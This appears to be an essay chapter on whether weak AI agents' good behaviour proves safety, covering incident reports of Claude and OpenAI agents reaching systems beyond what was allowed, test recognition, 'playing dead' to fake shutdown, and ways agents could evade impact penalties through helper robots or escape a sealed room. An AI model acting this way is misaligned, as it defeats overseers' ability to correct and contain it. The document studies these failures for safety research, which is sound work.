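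Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which individual Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Whatever the models believed, these cases are weak evidence about what they would do in a setting they clearly understood to be real.

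Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three of these cases and one from the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic blames weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness also describes the OpenAI agents quite well. If it is typical, people should expect trouble from weak agents whenever an ordinary task gets hard and a forbidden way to complete it is available.

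### What good behaviour while weak proves

Most agents in most tests do not seek power. To see how reassuring this is, suppose that 20 percent of agents are dangerous, meaning they would seize control if they could, and the other 80 percent are safe, meaning they never would. We test 1,000 agents and assume for now that all 800 safe ones pass.

In the first test, the agents have no real opportunity, so a dangerous agent gains nothing by revealing itself and passes 95 percent of the time. 190 of the 200 dangerous agents pass, along with all 800 safe ones, so the dangerous share falls only from 20 percent to 19 percent. In the second test, the agents have what looks like a real opportunity, and dangerous ones pass only 20 percent of the time. Only 40 of the 200 dangerous agents pass, along with the 800 safe ones, so the dangerous share falls to about 5 percent.

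In general, if d is the share of dangerous agents at the start and q is the chance that one of them passes, the dangerous share among those that pass is

dq/(dq + 1 − d)

How strongly a passed test supports the claim that an agent is harmless depends on how likely a harmful agent would be to pass it too. Having little power makes a harmful agent more likely to pass, because an agent that is waiting until it is stronger will pass every test it takes before then.

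An agent may also recognise the second test as a test. If dangerous agents recognise it half the time, and always behave well when they do, q rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the dangerous share of the agents that pass rises from 5 to 13 percent.

Repeating a weak test probably won't make up for its weakness, because the results are probably not independent. An agent that passes one round because it has no opportunity has none in the next round either. If the results were independent, about 31 rounds of the first test would provide as much evidence as one round of the second. But suppose 5 percent of the dangerous agents are reckless and always fail, while the rest always pass. The first round then removes the reckless ones, and the next thousand rounds leave the dangerous share at 19 percent.

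Safe agents also fail tests sometimes, by accident or because they misread their instructions. If they fail 5 percent of the time, 10 dangerous agents and 40 safe ones among the 1,000 fail the first test. Dangerous agents then make up 20 percent of the failures, the same as their share at the start, so the test is worthless because safe and dangerous agents are equally likely to pass it. In the second test, 160 dangerous agents and 40 safe ones fail, so a failure raises the probability that an agent is dangerous to 80 percent.

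Counts of real incidents need the same care. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds turned up those three, a fourth that Anthropic had already found, and no others as serious. The rate in this search was about one in 120 million, mostly because so many of the added transcripts gave the model no chance to do anything similar. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to reach the second stage of the search.

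In the July incident, agents' behavior depended on their opportunities. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the evaluation, and most never used the message board. Nearly all of the agents already on the board joined the attack, so the other agents' uneventful runs are weak evidence of what they would have done if they had found the board.

### When safe behaviour carries over to a new setting

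A test might still support a conclusion about a new setting if that setting is similar enough to the one tested. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, worked out when this is true for shutdown. They chose shutdown because an agent that doesn't resist it can do only limited damage before someone notices and turns it off. Such an agent also has no reason to hide its aims to stay on.

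The first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function in a Markov decision process (MDP). Some states, such as being off, count as safe, and an agent that enters this set of states never leaves it. A policy is ε-optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best possible value. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts.

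To compare two settings, we need a distance between them. Gunter and colleagues use one that treats two states as close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

c_R and c_T are weights that add up to 1, with c_T at least as large as γ. W is the least effort needed to turn one set of transition probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more effort the further apart they are. The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states. The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance between any state in one and the closest state in the other.

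If an MDP is (N, ε)-safe, any sufficiently similar MDP is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new one is too close to a safe state (Theorem 5.7). For example, suppose a delivery robot in a test office is switched off within 50 steps on average under every policy that scores within 2 points of the best one. In a sufficiently similar office that meets this condition, the robot is switched off within 51 steps on average under every policy that scores within 1 point of the best.

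The theorem works because staying on indefinitely in the test office earns the robot at least 2 points less than the best policy, and a small enough change cannot make up that difference. Suppose the robot could gain 50 points by leaving through the locked street door. If the lock now fails once in 10,000 attempts, all the attempts the robot could ever make add only about 0.05 points at γ = 0.9, but about 25 at γ = 0.9999. The more patient the agent is, the smaller a change has to be before we can ignore it.

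The condition about safe states rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose an agent can enter a state that looks like being off, but in which it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming active again at each step. It will stay there for 1,000 steps on average. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the distance between this state and being off can be 0.01 or less. Theorem 5.10 shows that a change of this kind, however small, can produce an MDP in which no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state.

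The paper describes this as deceptive behaviour, but the construction models a faulty off switch equally well. Every action that used to lead to the off state now leads to the imitation, so the agent has no way to shut down properly. In either case, people testing an agent have to check that it really is off when it appears to be, and a short test may not reveal the difference.

A second set of results covers fixed policies such as language models, which need not be optimal for anything. Gunter and colleagues represent each state by the numbers that encode the input inside the model and by facts about the world missing from that input. The model's output changes only gradually as these numbers change. Under certain conditions, this limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall when inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing.

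Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees may cover little. The permitted change may be too small to be useful. An agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. Any MDP also counts as safe under their definition if each step carries a 1 in N chance of shutdown. With N = 1,000, an agent would still have a 37 percent chance of being on after 1,000 steps. The distance is also slow to compute. In the worst case, doubling the number of states in both MDPs multiplies the computing time by more than 32.

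The greater difficulty for an agent that starts weak is that gaining power changes its situation a lot. If the pi program behaves well with a text window, the theorem may also cover small changes, such as a slightly different text window and slightly different employees. But access to a data centre changes what its actions lead to, and access to a shared message board can do the same overnight. The results are most useful for keeping a weak agent's situation as it was during testing, and they help little in predicting what it would do with more power.

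### A judgement that rests on limited ability

The same problem arises when a company decides whether its current models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. It also claims that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds. For the pervasive kind, Anthropic rates prevention as only "somewhat likely".

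Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

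The reason the risk is low affects how much it can rise as a system becomes more capable. Suppose one system has a 20 percent chance of being willing to seize control and, if willing, a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Another has a 0.4 percent chance of being willing and, if willing, a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Both pose a 0.2 percent risk. If the first system's chance of success rises to 50 percent, its risk becomes 10 percent. The second system's risk would be only 0.4 percent even if it were certain to succeed when willing.

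Anthropic lists several ways its judgement could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Because models' time horizons are growing quickly, any judgement that relies on their limited ability has to be made again for each new model, even if the previous one had a clean record.

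## Designs that keep a weak agent from growing

The simplest way to keep an agent weak is to give it few resources, such as one slice of a server with no money and no network. This limits what the agent starts with but not what it gains later. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of resources, grows by 10 percent a day and becomes dangerous at 1,000 units, which takes 73 days. Cutting its starting resources to a tenth delays this by 24 days. Halving its growth rate instead delays it by 69 days, and if people stop its growth altogether, it never becomes dangerous.

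A design can keep a weak agent from growing by ensuring that no series of actions leads to power. It can also ensure that power comes too late or in the wrong place to increase the agent's reward. Or it can change what the agent tries to achieve, so that the agent has no motive to seek power.

### A penalty for changing what the agent can do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works on the motive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, leave the agent its task but charge it for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals:

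Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

R is the task reward. Q₁ to Qₙ belong to n auxiliary goals, which the designers can generate at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued only that goal afterwards. ∅ means doing nothing, so each term compares taking action a with waiting for one step. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

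Suppose someone offers the pi program a data centre, an offer it must accept at once or lose. If it waits, it could score 4 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, but with the data centre it could score 9 and 11. The penalty is 5 + 5 = 10 and the scale is also 10, so at λ = 0.67, the researchers' default, the deduction for accepting is 0.67. Answering an ordinary question might change the two scores to 4.1 and 5.9, for a deduction of only 0.013.

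The researchers mainly wanted to keep mistakes in the reward function correctable. An agent that can still do well at random goals can probably still do well at the goal its designers should have given it. The penalty also discourages gaining power, because power helps the agent achieve nearly every goal.

### The off-switch gridworld

One of their test environments, called Correction, is a small grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, so it can't earn the reward without resisting shutdown. The best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and earn nothing.

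An ordinary learning agent disables its off switch. An agent penalised only for losing abilities does too, because staying on doesn't reduce its abilities. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains in ability as well as losses.

Even then, comparing an action with a single step of waiting gives the wrong answer. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal's value is 250. If it waits a step, it can still disable the switch at the next one, so the value is 249, a difference of only 1. The full design instead compares the values after each choice has been followed by several steps in which the agent does nothing. By then, the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it waited, so the values are 250 and 0.

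With this longer comparison, the agent left the switch alone. A simpler version without it disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and with λ above 1 it never reached the goal in any of the grids. The full design achieved the best outcome in all five environments. The other four tested whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt after collecting its reward, or block a moving pallet. In the crate environment, about five random auxiliary goals were enough.

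The longer comparison is much less effective against a gradual gain in power. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward only after 100 steps, each certain to succeed. Waiting delays that reward by one step, which lowers its value by 0.4 percent. The agent is therefore penalized about 0.004λ for each step and about 0.4λ for all 100, or 0.27 at λ = 0.67. A task reward of 1 would easily outweigh this. Following both choices forward does not change the result, because an agent that has waited can still start gaining power later. The chance to avoid shutdown disappears while the agent waits, but a path to a data centre may stay open for months.

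### Results in the Game of Life

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. Their single auxiliary goal came from a network trained to compress each view of the grid into one number.

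The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

In further runs on the first task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, so the figure of 28 percent may make the method look better than it is. Turner and colleagues also tested most agents in the same environments where the agents had trained, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

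The penalty thus protected things the designers had never mentioned, often with little loss in task performance. But the experiments are weak evidence about growth, because a SafeLife agent has no resources to accumulate. In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and concedes that the work offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

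### Separating useful plans from catastrophic ones

A penalty on impact also penalizes useful work, because being useful requires changing something. Suppose an agent scores each plan by its value minus λ times its impact. Answering questions has a value of 4 and an impact of 1, seizing a data centre has a value of 10 and an impact of 20, and doing nothing has 0 for both. The agent does nothing if λ is above 4, answers questions if λ is between about 0.32 and 4, and seizes the data centre if λ is below about 0.32.

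Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. In this example the designers can stop well before λ is low enough for the agent to seize the data centre. But if seizing the data centre had a measured impact of only 2, answering questions would never be the best plan. The agent would do nothing at any λ above 5 and seize the data centre at any λ below 5. The method therefore works only if the measure gives every catastrophic plan far more impact than the useful ones, and the designers lower λ in small enough steps.

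*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces this manual search with a statistical procedure that adjusts λ while the agent runs. The procedure guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is valuable for mistakes people can repair, but much less valuable for a takeover, because a single failure may leave nobody able to adjust λ again.

### Passing power to a helper

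The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it can miss power that the agent hands to something else. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong demonstrated this with a gridworld robot that can build a second robot. The first robot programs the second to help or hinder it just enough to keep the first robot's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal unchanged. The first robot then avoids any further penalty by doing nothing for the rest of the episode, while the second, which the penalty doesn't cover, is free to gain power.

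Building a second robot would be hard for the office delivery robot. The pi program might need only permission to start another program.

Turner replied by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. This design would penalize the agent only for becoming better able to earn its task reward. A helper that kept this ability constant would also stop the agent from doing better at its task, so there would be no reason to build the helper.

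Armstrong found a way around this version too. The agent designs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building it on time, but not if the agent finishes a turn late. The agent is then equally well placed whether it works on the helper or pauses, so there is no difference from doing nothing to penalise. Turner largely agreed that an agent can undermine the penalty if it can restrict its own future actions. The revised version also loses much of the original protection against side effects, since breaking a vase may make no difference to the agent's task. Armstrong's argument is the stronger one, at least for agents clever enough to design such a helper, which a weak agent may not yet be.

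Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies less on the penalty. An extension of AUP is one of five parts of the agent's objective, alongside deference to people, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task. Nayebi ranks the parts and weights them so that a gain in a lower-ranked part can't make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. The agent then has reasons to accept shutdown that don't depend on measuring its impact correctly.

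### Short horizons

An agent with a short horizon can still gain power, but it has no reason to, because the rewards would arrive too late to count. Suppose the pi program calculates 1 million decimals a day on its slice of the server. It could instead spend 30 days acquiring a data centre, calculating nothing in the meantime, and then produce 100 million a day. With a daily discount factor γ, its total discounted output in millions of decimals is 1/(1 − γ) if it stays on the server and 100γ³⁰/(1 − γ) if it acquires the data centre. Acquiring the data centre is therefore better only if γ is above about 0.86.

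Designers can also use episodes of a fixed length. The program then counts every decimal within the episode equally and ignores everything after it.

| Length of the climb | Daily output afterwards | Climb pays if γ per day is above | Shortest episode in which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100 million | 0.86 | 31 days |
| 30 days | 10 billion | 0.74 | 31 days |
| 5 days | 100 million | 0.40 | 6 days |

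Even an agent that heavily discounts future reward can seek power if the eventual reward is large enough. Ending the episode at a fixed time is a stronger safeguard, because the agent gets no reward from power it would gain only after the end. Both safeguards fail if the agent can gain power quickly. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents got from a shared message board to Hugging Face's servers in three days, so a one-week episode would have given them more than enough time.

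Those agents also show that caring only about the current run doesn't make an agent harmless, since outside access looked useful to them before their runs ended.

Designers also cannot be sure that training an agent over a short horizon will give it only short-term goals. An agent trained in ten-minute episodes gets no reward for anything that happens later, but it may still learn a goal that extends further, much as the CoinRun agent learned a goal its designers had not intended.

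A short horizon makes an agent unsuited to tasks whose value appears late, as with the office robot's coffee at γ = 0.5. An agent that ignores everything after today gains nothing from a drug that proves itself in a five-year trial or a bridge that needs little repair over the next thirty years. People can get the agent to do some of these tasks by judging its work at the end of each episode and rewarding what looks promising. The agent then has a reason to impress the judges, which requires good work only if they can distinguish it from work that merely looks good.

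### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that combines short episodes with physical isolation. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

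Suppose an episode allows 100 messages, and the agent uses the 40th to persuade the operator to leave the room and rent a data centre. Leaving ends the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could have earned with the last 60 messages, and the data centre comes too late to earn it more. The room keeps the agent from gaining outside power during the episode, and power gained afterwards can't increase its reward.

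This protection doesn't depend on the agent being weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often. They expect it to do far better than people. Even an agent that knew exactly how to take over the world would gain nothing by doing so, as long as it understood its situation correctly.

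That condition is hard to meet because the agent has to learn how its rewards arise. It could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience perfectly. But an agent that believes the second might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the cell. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a restatement of the result, repeats the warning that a diagram with the right causal arrows doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

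Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent give less initial weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens within an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, three extra cells cut a model's initial weight by a factor of a million. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens.

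A model counts as benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Theorem 5 states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the models the agent considers include the true description of the world, and that the policies it considers include the one the mentor actually follows. Cohen and colleagues meet this requirement by letting the agent consider an enormous range of computable models, more than any real computer could work through. A practical version would have to consider far fewer. If those left out the truth, the proof would not ensure that the agent's predictions became accurate or that its model became benign.

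The second assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible for a model that simulates the outside world in detail, but less obvious for a short, mistaken rule about a memory cell, which might need hardly any extra space. Cohen and colleagues cite some evidence from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the more successful ones used more memory in larger environments. That supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test whether dangerous models are larger than the true one.

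The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument needs a room that lets no information out. Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known channel. A software flaw or an unknown channel would let information out during the episode, while the agent still had rewards to gain. In the July incident, a shared store for software packages was such a channel.

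Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't give a number of episodes after which the agent is safe. A new agent with inaccurate beliefs might therefore still try to influence the outside world. A very small β doesn't solve this, because the true model needs memory too. A small β also lowers the true model's starting weight and may delay the agent in accepting it.

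The operator also carries the agent's answers out of the room. The agent has no reason to use them to gain power, but it has a reason to make them convincing, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this failure by trial and error, and suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best case against its own proposal. This approach is reasonable for a faulty argument, but less so if people have already built something from a faulty design.

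### Objectives that preserve human power

Several researchers have tried to replace the agent's motive with a concern for what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give a robot no task at all. It tries to increase people's power, which they measure by how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably:

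W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₙ²)

Vᵢ is the probability that the person would reach goal i if they wanted to, given the robot's behaviour and a model of human limitations. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two further outcomes, can reach any of four goals with a probability of one half, so their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives the robot a reason to make people's options dependable.

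To combine several people, let X be the sum inside the logarithm for each person. The robot's reward falls as the sum of 1/X over all people rises. If two people have two certain options each, that sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with only one certain option, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no number of extra options for the other can make up for it. This protects the least powerful, and it should reduce the harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues found, as long as the robot's model includes everyone it affects.

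The robot also maximises this reward only "softly", which means it favours better actions without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham hope this limits the damage if their measure misses something important about power.

The objective was tested in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from a goal cell. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result shows that a robot can be useful without guessing anyone's goal, but the experiment is a poor test of restraint because the grid offered the robot nothing to gain at the person's expense.

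Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other simple situations is more worrying. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will generally keep only the pause button working, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. It may mislead people about how others will behave if that helps them reach more goals. It may also end up with more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. A weak robot with this objective has a reason to grow, since a stronger robot can help people reach more goals.

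Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from explicit axioms. One axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the total unchanged, which makes the robot focus on people with little power. They argue that the robot's willingness to accept correction should emerge from the objective without a separate rule. They leave experiments to a companion paper. The pause button would be a good first test.

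Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a related idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained it to complete text only while the continuation is predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real choice. Suppose the cutoff is a combined probability of 0.3, and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first three words have a combined probability of about 0.41 and all four about 0.08, so the model learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

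In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer. With simulated programmers, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over an assistant trained in the usual way on examples. Ellis and colleagues thus found that leaving decisions to people can make an assistant more useful. But their assistant could only suggest text, so they did not test whether it would still leave decisions to people if it could gain resources by making them itself.

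Designs that change an agent's motives also depend on training that produces the intended motives. If the faulty training that gave the pi program its goal had instead been meant to make it care about human power, the program might have learned to care about a rough substitute, such as how many buttons people have in front of them. Cutting its network connection would limit the program regardless of the goal it had learned.
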